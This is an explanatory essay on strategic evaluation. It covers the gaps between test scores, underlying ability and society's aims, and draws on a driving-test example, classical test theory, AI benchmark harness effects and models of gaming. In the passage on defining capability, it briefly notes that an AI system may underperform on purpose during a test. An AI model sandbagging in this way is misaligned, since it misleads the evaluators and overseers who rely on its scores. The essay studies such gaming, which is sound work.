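# The gaps between a test score, the ability tested and society's purpose

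## The three parties and the three gaps

A test uses a brief observation of a person, firm or machine to judge whether it has some property that matters to other people. It might check whether a learner can drive safely, whether a factory keeps within its pollution limit, or whether an AI system would help a stranger make a weapon. Those other people seldom run the test themselves. They leave it to a school, examining board, employer or auditor, and act on the result. Strategic evaluation is the study of how that result is affected when the party taking the test and the party running it both have their own interests.

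The framework comes from four researchers at Cornell, who presented it in *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023). They wanted test designers to face the moral scrutiny that usually falls on test takers. The framework has three parties. The subject takes the test and may be a person, a firm, an AI system, or the developer who prepares the system. The evaluator designs or runs the test. Society is whoever originally wanted the answer. The term is deliberately broad and covers both a regulator with power over the evaluator and a set of public values that no official body enforces.

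Three gaps between these parties can make results misleading. The first is between a subject's underlying ability and its performance on the test. The second is between what the test is designed to measure and the evaluator's aim, which is the property the evaluator actually wants to find or reward. The third is between the evaluator's aim and society's objective, which is the property society wanted identified when it gave the evaluator the job.

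### Why society leaves testing to someone else

The plain reason is incapacity. A legislature can decide that only safe drivers should hold licences, but it cannot sit in the passenger seat.

AI is a current example. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that evaluations take a lot of time and money and need privileged information (data, logs, access to the model) that the large developers hold. Lawmakers have begun to give the work to outside experts. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations earn a state designation as independent verifiers by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require developers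 to hire one.

Whoever does the testing usually also chooses the tasks, the conditions, the pass mark and the wording of the report. In AI, the developers being tested have kept many of these choices. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers as largely dictating what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what the public sees. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models also risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

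The subject wants to pass without spending too much. Evaluators' aims vary more. An evaluator may want fees, repeat custom or a reputation for rigour, or may be curious about something else. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes evaluators who want to pick the best of several systems, those who want to understand why a system behaves as it does, and those who want to give assurance about its limits. These aims are all respectable, but a regulator who needs assurance can go wrong by relying on a test built to rank products.

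### A driving test run by a private centre

Suppose that a transport ministry is short of examiners, so it licenses a private centre to test learner drivers. The centre is invented (in Britain, civil servants test drivers), but British evidence is relevant to much of what happens in it. The ministry wants to license people who will drive safely on their own for years, including in rain, in heavy traffic and after dark. A real minister describes a similar aim in the foreword to the Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026), writing that the goal of learning to drive "extends far beyond simply passing a test".

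The centre's owner collects a fee for each test, and learners choose between centres by their pass rates, so passing more learners brings him more customers. (An owner with no rival nearby would be tempted to fail more of them, since a learner who fails pays again.) The only check on him is that the ministry looks up who passed any new driver who crashes within the first few months. He therefore wants to pass anyone who is unlikely to crash that soon.

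Ruth drives well, but on the day she is so nervous that she pulls out in front of a van, and she fails. This is an example of the first gap arising through nobody's fault, and in real driving tests that gap is wide. For *Driving Tests* (2001), Baughan and Sexton persuaded 366 British learners who had already booked a test to take a second one within a few days. Neither the learners nor the second examiner knew the first result. The two results matched for 64% of the learners, while 20% failed and then passed, and 16% passed and then failed. If the results had been unrelated, about 52% would still have matched at those pass rates, so they matched only somewhat more often than by chance. Differences between examiners explain little of the inconsistency, because two examiners in the same car nearly always agree. Baughan and Sexton attribute most of it to borderline learners, whose best driving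 would barely earn them a pass.

A simplified model of theirs shows why such learners get erratic results. Treat serious faults as random events, so that a learner who averages $\lambda$ of them per drive has a probability $e^{-\lambda}$ of making none. If a single fault means failure, two tests agree with probability

$$e^{-2\lambda} + (1 - e^{-\lambda})^2.$$

The two tests agree 96% of the time for a very poor learner who averages four faults per drive. For a middling learner who averages one, they agree 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

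Colin can barely read a junction, but he passes his driving test because he has driven the centre's only route forty times. This is the first gap again, but here it results from a strategy called gaming by a subject, which means raising a score without a matching change in the ability tested. If he had spent the forty drives on unfamiliar roads, his score and his ability would have risen together, which would have been improvement. When Britain's Driving Standards Agency stopped publishing its test routes in October 2010, the road safety minister said that learning them by rote would not teach people to drive "safely and independently", according to the BBC's *Driving test routes no longer available online*. In the same month, the agency added to the test about ten minutes of driving without step-by-step directions.

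Moira drives competently by day but has never driven in the dark. The centre tests only in daylight, and she passes. Her result is accurate about her daylight driving, because she would pass again tomorrow on a route she had never seen. But the owner would rather not have passed her, because she may well crash when the winter nights come. He measures daylight driving as a proxy for something he cannot measure directly, and the second gap is the part of what he wants to know that the proxy misses.

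The real British test also left out driving in the dark, for a reason unrelated to profit. DVSA's *What the driving test eyesight check might be like in the future* (2022), a post from the government agency that runs the test, explains that the law allowed the eyesight check only in good daylight, so examiners could not test before sunrise or after sunset. In a survey, one in ten new drivers said they had actively avoided driving in the dark since passing.

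Derek follows too closely and speeds up on wet roads. He will probably get away with it for a year or two. The ministry would not want him on the road, but the owner wants to pass him, so the centre's examiners mark close following as a minor fault. The test works as the owner intends, and the third gap is between what he intends and what the ministry wants. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls a structural version of this problem "evaluator capture", in which an evaluator depends for revenue on the companies it evaluates. The precedents it gives include the credit-rating agencies that, before 2008, were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated.

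A simple question picks out each gap.

- For the first gap: would the subject get the same result on another day, or on a version of the test that it had not prepared for? Another day would rescue Ruth, and another route would sink Colin.
- For the second gap: if every result were accurate, would the evaluator know what it wanted to know? Moira's accurate pass leaves the owner ignorant of how she drives at night.
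- For the third gap: if the evaluator passed exactly the subjects it wanted to pass, would society be content? With Derek among them, the ministry would not be.

### States and sets

Laufer and colleagues formalise this in a small model. Its basic element is the state, a full description of a subject, including how it acquired its ability and the conditions of the test. Two learners who drive the centre's route equally well are in different states if one has learned to drive and the other has learned only the route. Any practical test is imperfect because there are enormously many states, and an examiner who sees one short drive cannot tell which one a learner is in.

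A property can then be written as the set of states that have it. Four sets matter.

$I_s$ is the set of states that have the property society wanted identified. In this example, those are the states in which the learner will drive safely alone, by day and by night, for years. Ruth is in $I_s$, even though she was nervous on the day of the test.

$I_e$ contains the states that have the property the evaluator wants. For the owner, these are the states in which a new driver will probably not crash in the first few months. Derek is in $I_e$ but outside $I_s$.

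The passing set $P$ contains all states in which a subject passes the test. Colin is in $P$ but in neither of the other two sets, since even the owner would turn him away if he could see how Colin handles an unfamiliar junction.

The reachable set, $R$, holds every state a learner could end in after using a budget of effort. Anil, another learner, has not taken the test yet and has money for ten lessons. He begins in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_1$. Ten lessons on varied roads would put him in $P$ and, let us suppose, in $I_s$ as well, while ten laps of the centre's route would put him in $P$ only. Both outcomes lie in $R$, and he can pass only because $R$ and $P$ overlap. Unlike the other three sets, $R$ differs from learner to learner, and someone with money for forty lessons has a larger one.

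$R$ is easy to overlook because a test looks like a way to sort people who are already good or bad at something. Baughan and Sexton argue that the driving test works mainly by making learners practise before they drive alone, since most people who fail practise more and come back. It can do this even if its verdicts on borderline candidates are unreliable. The ministry should therefore care about Anil's easiest way into $P$. The test makes the roads safer if that way goes through $I_s$, but mostly wastes his money if it consists of driving the test route over and over.

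The third gap is the mismatch between $I_s$ and $I_e$. The first and second gaps both appear as mismatches between $I_e$ and $P$, because the model has no separate set for what the test is designed to measure.

### What the two-player models left out

Before 2023, computer scientists who studied strategic behaviour mostly used models with two players. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), gave the standard version. It opens with the example of a school that learns that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success and starts using it in admissions. Parents respond by buying an attic full of books that nobody reads.

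In the formal game a player named Jury publishes a classifier $f$, a rule that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant. A player named Contestant, whose true features are $x$, sees the rule and may change his features to $\Delta(x)$ at a cost. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2 to him, so he makes the change whenever the cheapest one that gets him accepted costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is

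$$\Pr\{h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\},$$

the probability that her decision on the altered features agrees with the correct verdict $h$ on the original ones.

The whole game depends on $h$, which is given from outside. In the driving centre example, if $h$ stands for the owner's standard, Colin is an error that the owner should design out, and Derek is a correct decision. If $h$ stands for the ministry's standard, Jury wants exactly what the ministry wants, and the game leaves out the owner's interest in pass rates. A game with only one $h$ therefore cannot represent the third gap. Jury also tries to match the verdict on the original features, so if she accepts a learner who began below the standard and honestly trained his way above it, that counts as a mistake. Laufer and colleagues instead judge the state a subject ends in, so Anil gets credit for his lessons.

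Hardt and colleagues had good reason to simplify. They wanted efficient algorithms for building rules that resist gaming, and they found them for a broad class of cost functions. The simplification becomes a problem when later researchers apply it to hiring, lending and admissions, where people often dispute the institution's own aim. Laufer and colleagues remark that the two-player structure is so central to this literature that researchers often do not state it as an assumption. The structure remains common. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) still sets one decision maker, who wants accuracy, against the people who alter their features.

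Others had doubted the arrangement before the 2023 paper. Some computer scientists had already counted subjects' effort as a loss to society, or had shown that gaming widens inequality when some subjects can do more of it than others. Laufer and colleagues also credit two legal scholars, Cofone and Strandburg, who observed in 2019 that institutions often keep their algorithms secret to prevent gaming, and so presume that their own interests match society's. Laufer and colleagues added the evaluator's aim to the model, separate from society's objective, so that the same analysis could cover a learner who games the test and an owner who builds it to suit himself. They applied the model to hiring, grade inflation and athletics.

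### One bad licence, several possible causes

Suppose a newly licensed driver who cannot cope in the dark hits a cyclist one November evening. The ministry's file shows a pass followed by a crash, which has at least three possible explanations. The centre may have tested her at dusk, and she passed by luck (noise). The law may have kept the centre from testing after sunset, which the owner regretted (an honest design limit). Or the owner may have been able to run evening tests but chose not to because they would have lowered his pass rate (self-interest).

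Laufer and colleagues argue that this ambiguity gives evaluators useful "wiggle room". Every measurement is imperfect, so an evaluator with a hidden aim can escape blame by pointing to the imperfections. For example, an owner who benefits from the daylight rule can complain about it just as much as an owner harmed by it.

The ministry can learn more from patterns across many results than from a single crash. Noise of the kind Baughan and Sexton measured causes some learners to fail who would have passed on another day, and others to pass who would have failed. Deliberate leniency only adds passes. Leaving night driving out of the test has the same effect, whoever designed the test and for whatever reason, so a record skewed towards passes does not prove deliberate leniency.

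The evaluator's response to a known defect is better evidence. DVSA was asking for a change in the law that would let it test in the dark, which counts in its favour. But its motives were mixed, since its post puts more test slots and shorter waiting lists first, and safer driving at night second. The invented centre would provide such evidence if the ministry lifted the daylight rule. Its owner would then have a reason to start evening tests if they wanted capable night drivers, but not if they only wanted passes. An honest owner might still decide against evening tests because of the wages.

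## Ability and performance when nobody is gaming

Ruth failed her driving test because she was nervous, and nobody had cheated. Linguists and psychologists describe cases like hers using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. "Ability" in the first gap means competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". She knows how to conjugate "swim", but her attention lapsed.

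People could use this distinction to excuse any failure unless there is some way to check whether it applies. Developmental psychologists check by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as though they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did expect things to fall. The same method can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers never learn to speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, it became more reasonable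 to conclude that he lacked the competence.

### Fair comparisons of people and machines

Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins, wanted researchers to take the same care with machines. His examples were image classifiers, then notorious for bizarre mistakes such as labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough. Many researchers took these mistakes as proof that machines see quite differently from people. Firestone objected that people and machines face different constraints, and he collected experiments in which the difference shrank once researchers allowed for those constraints.

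Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a classifier call a cat a dog. Elsayed and colleagues gave classifiers a human limitation by putting a model of the retina in front of them. The changes that still fooled the classifiers made the cat look doglike to people too. Zhou and Firestone tested people under a limitation that classifiers have, which is that they must pick from a fixed list of labels. A classifier that labels a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle" cannot answer "grey bars on a swirling background" because that isn't on its list. People who had to pick from such a list chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

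A fair comparison of people and machines sometimes needs different test materials for each. Ullman and colleagues found that people's recognition of a cropped image drops abruptly below a certain patch size, while a machine's declines gradually. But they had selected the patches to suit people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches to suit the machine, its accuracy also dropped abruptly.

One difference remained after this treatment. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People learned one of these problems from six examples, while the best network had not learned it after a million. Neither blurred vision nor a restricted list of answers could explain the failure, and even ducklings manage similar tasks. Firestone accepted the failure as a real lack of competence in those networks, comparable to Nim's.

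In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the argument to language models. They criticize researchers for applying the distinction in only one direction, doubting that a model's successes show ability but accepting its failures as evidence that it lacks ability. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

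Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They define it this way to avoid attributing "knowledge" to software. Judging competence then depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal. Lewis and Mitchell tested models on puzzles in which the solver works out how one string of letters changed and makes the same change to another. The models scored lower when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a programming tool. The scores alone cannot settle the dispute over whether counting is part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it.

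Some researchers doubt that the distinction between competence and performance suits language models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) leaves the question open. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that, if the distinction applies, the probabilities a model assigns to sentences should count as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This works for grammar, where an evaluator can check whether the model gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". But it is hard to see which probability would show whether a model can break into a computer network over several hours.

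### What a reliable score can hide

Classical test theory, the traditional mathematics of educational testing, starts from the scores instead:

$$X = T + E$$

$X$ is the score a person gets. $T$, the "true score", is the average the person would get over infinitely many attempts at the same test, with no memory of earlier attempts. $E$ is the error on the day, which averages zero over those attempts. The National Research Council's *Knowing What Students Know* (2001) lists the timing of a test and a student's health that day among the things unrelated to achievement that affect scores.

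The theory takes errors to be unrelated to true scores, so across a group of people the variances add up: $\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)$. Reliability, which measures how consistent the results would be on repetition, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Rearranging gives the standard error of measurement, the typical size of $E$:

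$$\text{standard error} = \mathrm{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is $15 \times \sqrt{0.10} \approx 4.7$. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of a person's scores will fall within about 9.3 points of their true score ($1.96 \times 4.74$). Someone with a true score of 100 will therefore usually score between 91 and 109. If the pass mark is 105, that person will pass about one attempt in seven, even on a test this consistent.

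The name "true score" is misleading, because $T$ is the expected score on this test and is not defined in terms of the ability the test is meant to measure. Ruth's nerves belong in $E$ if she was nervous only that morning, but in $T$ if she performs badly from nerves in front of every examiner. In that second case, her low average is her true score. Colin's forty laps of the route also raise his $T$, because he would pass on that route again tomorrow. Question format can affect $T$ too, since a student who freezes at multiple choice will do so on every repeat of the test.

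A steady bias can make a test more reliable but less informative about ability. Suppose that ability $A$ could go on the same scale as the scores, and that each person also has a steady bias $B$, so that $T = A + B$. In the example above, let ability account for all of $T$ at first, so that its variance is 202.5 and the errors contribute another 22.5. Now suppose some people have habits that raise or lower their scores every time, unrelated to their ability, with a standard deviation of 8. This adds 64 to the variance of $T$. Reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.92, while the share of the score variance that comes from ability falls from 90% to 70%. Reliability therefore cannot establish construct validity, which concerns whether a score supports claims about the ability.

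Averaging the results of repeated tests reduces $E$ but not $B$. To find $B$, the tester has to change the test. The National Research Council describes how the psychologist Robert Siegler studied children's understanding of a balance scale. He devised six kinds of problem so that children using different rules would make different mistakes. He did this instead of simply asking them because some would repeat what they had heard at school and others would be unable to explain what they knew. A child who looks only at the weights is right whenever the heavier side goes down. A more advanced child, who knows that distance also matters but cannot combine it with weight, has to guess when the two conflict. On some of those problems, the child who understands less will score higher. Only the pattern across all six kinds shows which rule a child is using. More than 80% of Siegler's subjects, aged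 5 to 17, followed one of his four rules consistently.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

For an AI system, the conditions of a test include the software that connects it to the test. To play a board game, a language model needs a program that shows it the board, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it sees. This program is called a harness, or scaffold. Evaluators choose it as part of elicitation, which covers all the instructions, tools, time and other conditions that bring out a subject's ability during a test.

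In September 2026, a change of harness raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so it is not just the share of games solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

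| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49.8K | $23.5K |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38.2K | $21.3K |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48.1K | $19.3K |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40.7K | $18.8K |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37.3K | $18.1K |
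| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26.1K | $17.3K |

The two headline scores are the best that each harness achieved, and they come from different effort settings. The smallest gap at any one setting is about 36 points. The higher-scoring harness also cost less throughout, so a bigger budget does not explain its higher scores.

The two setups differed mostly in memory. On the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this might matter, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game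 again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces). OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support its finding.

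ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that treats all providers alike, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning, so a test without it does not match real use. Both have a point, but using the same harness for every model may still put some at a disadvantage, since a model trained to use its earlier reasoning probably loses more than others when the harness discards it.

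For a comparison with people, Firestone's principle favours the Provider Adapter, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember earlier moves, although they had no scratch pad. Firestone also warned against comparing machines with people at their best, so the human baseline needs care. ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

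For comparing models, 62.7% is the more useful number. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) sensibly recommends that evaluators use the same harness or closely matched ones when comparing models, but says each developer may use its own when complete systems are compared.

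One score describes Astra with its own notes and the other describes it with OpenAI's memory software, so neither measures Astra's ability alone. A better harness can add to what a model can do as well as reveal what it could already do. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation by itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize counts those results as the joint work of the model and its tools. That seems right, although Astra wrote the solvers itself, just as it produced the retained reasoning that it later reused.

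### What a larger budget buys

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores change with the amount of computation a model may use during the test. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier data from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models. In the main experiment each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual amount, and a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

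Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on three of the five main benchmarks, although one of them, FrontierMath, contributed only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. The results were most striking in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rises to 14 hours. Progress over the past year also appeared about 60% faster with the larger budget.

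In cybersecurity and software tasks, the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. In classical test theory, such a cap is a steady bias inside the true score $T$. Repeated runs at 2.5 million tokens could give very similar results and still all miss the same long tasks.

Some of the gain, however, comes from the feedback. In the cybersecurity tests, the models always received confirmation when they succeeded. That is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but much less so for someone answering an exam question, who does not normally get hundreds of tries and a reliable marker. McFadyen and colleagues found that such feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks.

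### Whether ability has a value of its own

After results like these, one might give up on ability and speak only of scores under stated conditions. AISI comes close, describing capability as a curve over computing budgets. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across structured conditions. Harding and Sharadin keep the everyday idea but build conditions into it. On their definition, which *Just aware enough* (2026) reports, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under a set of appropriate conditions. (The word "tries" is there because a subject may underperform on purpose, which is a form of gaming.)

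The older view, that ability is a fact about the subject, has some merit. A person who speaks only English cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin, even with a quiet room or an extra hour. If one model beats another on a task at every budget and on every harness, we can call it better at that task without specifying a budget. Researchers can occasionally find the ability inside the system. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found that it had already formed a circuit for the general method while memorised answers were still lowering its test scores. Millière and Rathkopf cite this as an example of competence that did not show in performance.

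This is a strong example, but it still depends on a condition. The circuit counts as an ability to add because it gives right answers once the memorised ones are removed. Even when what is inside the subject is definite, it may not yield a number until someone specifies the circumstances.

The right circumstances depend on what the evaluator needs to know. McFadyen and colleagues point out that large budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do with a model, and small budgets show what a poorly funded one could do. In Ruth's case, the ministry needs to know how she drives with nobody beside her, and a test with an examiner in the car cannot reproduce that condition.

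## Gaming by the people or systems tested

Colin has memorised the only route his driving test centre uses. If Anil spends his lessons on varied roads, an examiner could see the same faultless half-hour drive from both of them. Discouraging Colin's kind of preparation without discouraging Anil's requires a way to define the difference.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming by cause and effect. Let $X$ be the features an evaluator can observe, $\hat{Y}$ the verdict a rule assigns based on them, and $Y$ the quality the evaluator cares about. A subject who knows the rule changes some of the features. The change is improvement if it raises $Y$ along with $\hat{Y}$, and gaming if it raises only $\hat{Y}$.

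Suppose a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company has encouraged improvement. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't make anyone more skilled. The company's records of past applicants could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

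For a whole rule $f$, Miller and colleagues define the improvement it brings about as an average:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after subjects respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

They say that a rule encourages improvement if $I(f)$ is above zero and gaming otherwise. Because $I(f)$ is an average, it can be above zero even when a minority game the rule, so they also give a version for individuals. Oddly, a rule that nobody responds to counts as encouraging gaming, because its $I(f)$ is zero.

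An exam need not encourage gaming, even though its scores are effects of ability and do not cause it. Subjects will still improve their ability if that is the easiest way to raise their scores. In a small model by Miller and colleagues, the verdict depends only on an effect of ability, yet ability rises because changing cause and effect together takes less effort than changing the effect alone. Anil's choice between varied roads and laps of the route likewise depends on how much effort each takes.

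The evaluator therefore has to know what causes what and how hard each kind of preparation is. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure. Plausible guesses about that structure can be wrong. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes how later researchers have tried to learn the causal structure, for example by watching how people respond to a series of different rules.

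### Preparation that corrects a falsely low score

Suppose that Ruth loses ten points whenever an examiner is in the car because she is nervous, and that a few mock tests cure her nerves. Her score rises by ten points although she drives no better than before. By the causal criterion this is gaming, since $Y$ has not changed, even though the mock tests corrected a score that was too low.

The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999) distinguishes between preparation for school exams that inflates scores and preparation that makes them more accurate. Practising on the actual questions, or learning tricks for taking tests, can raise a score without improving the skill. Preparation that makes the format familiar and calms the student can make the score more accurate, because unfamiliarity and nerves were lowering it.

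In the previous section, a person's true score $T$ was ability $A$ plus a steady bias $B$. Ruth's mock tests moved her $B$ from −10 to 0, and Colin's forty laps might have moved his from 0 to +20. The causal criterion covers only whether $A$ has changed, so evaluators also need to check whether $B$ has moved towards zero or away from it. They can do this by seeing whether scores after the preparation agree better or worse with how people perform outside the test.

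A ten-hour coaching course might spend its first hour showing students the test's format and the other nine teaching them to guess answers from the way questions are worded. An evaluator can remove the advantage gained in the first hour by giving everyone the same introduction to the format. The National Research Council reports broad agreement that fair treatment includes a chance to become familiar with the format and access to practice materials.

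### Raising the bar

Hardt and colleagues worked on the narrower problem of finding rules that still give the right verdicts when people game them.

Their example of books in the home shows how this can work. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and any family will buy up to 30 books to secure a place. If the school sets the bar at 50, every home with 20 or more books can buy enough to get in. If it sets the bar at 80, only homes that started with 50 or more will reach it, and the school admits exactly the families it wanted. The drawback is that a family with 60 books has to buy 20 more just to qualify.

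This works because the cost of moving between two states depends on a price attached to each. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable:

$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

$x$ is where the subject starts, $y$ is where it ends, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the cost functions. For costs of this kind, the paper gives efficient ways to learn a nearly perfect rule from examples. In a test on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the approach beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little and the cost estimates were rough.

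*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they imply that, for any two states, moving in at least one direction is free. That is reasonable for books, since a family can always get rid of some. But if the school also valued music, either turning a bookish home into a musical one or the reverse would have to cost nothing. Hardt and colleagues proved that, with more general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that finding the best overall rule is computationally intractable and also considers rules that are only locally best.

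Raising the pass mark keeps pass-or-fail decisions accurate, but it doesn't make anyone learn. A teacher who sets an exam usually hopes that students will study for it.

### Making study pay better than shortcuts

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a student who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The teacher sees only the marks this effort produces, not the effort itself, and chooses how to combine the marks into a grade.

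Take a course with an exam and homework. An hour of study adds 1 point to both marks. An hour of cramming adds 1.5 points to the exam and nothing to the homework, and an hour of copying adds 1.5 points to the homework and nothing to the exam. A student with ten hours to spend would get these results:

| Ten hours spent on | Exam | Homework | Grade if the exam counts 50% | Grade if the exam counts 80% |
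|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cramming | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Copying | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 3 |

If a course grade gives the exam weight $w$ and the homework weight $1 - w$, an hour of study adds 1 point to the grade, an hour of cramming for the exam adds $1.5w$, and an hour of copying homework adds $1.5(1 - w)$. Studying raises the grade most only when $w$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and it ties with one of the shortcuts at either endpoint. At equal weights, the student does best to study, even though cramming raises the exam score more and copying raises the homework score more.

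If each shortcut instead adds 2.5 points an hour, study beats cramming only if $w$ is below 0.4 and beats copying only if $w$ is above 0.6, so no weighting makes study better than both. This is because a student who studied for ten hours and earned 10 points on each piece of work could have earned the same marks with four hours of cramming and four of copying, then used the other two hours to raise them further. At 1.5 points an hour, the shortcuts would have taken over thirteen hours to match those marks.

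Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this exchange into a general test. If study adds 1 point an hour to each mark and the shortcuts add $a$ and $b$ to theirs, the teacher can get students to spend all their effort on study only if

$$\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} \geq 1$$

The sum is 1.33 in the first version of the course and 0.8 in the second. They also prove that if any grading rule under which higher marks never hurt can get students to study, a simple weighted sum can too. With the stronger shortcuts, requiring a good mark in both parts would fail, because five hours of cramming and five of copying would earn 12.5 on each part, more than studying would.

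Adding another piece of work does help. Suppose the teacher brings in an oral exam that study also improves by 1 point an hour, and that has its own separate shortcut, which adds 2.5 points an hour. Matching ten hours of study would now take twelve hours of shortcuts. If each part counts for a third, ten hours on any one shortcut raise the grade by only 8.3 points. This partly supports the common advice to use several measures because they are harder to game together. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) repeats this advice and cites the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. The advice fails if one shortcut raises every measure, as when a student pays somebody else to do the whole course.

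In the model, the teacher knows how much each activity adds to each mark. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies subjects who know only part of the rule or of the causal relationships, and finds that a good rule can be hard to compute even when everyone has complete information.

Some responses to a rule do harm without being gaming in the ordinary sense. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's example of a tool that assessed risk to children partly from their family's use of public services such as food stamps. Eubanks argued that families might avoid help they needed for fear of being labeled high-risk.

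### Work that the test leaves out

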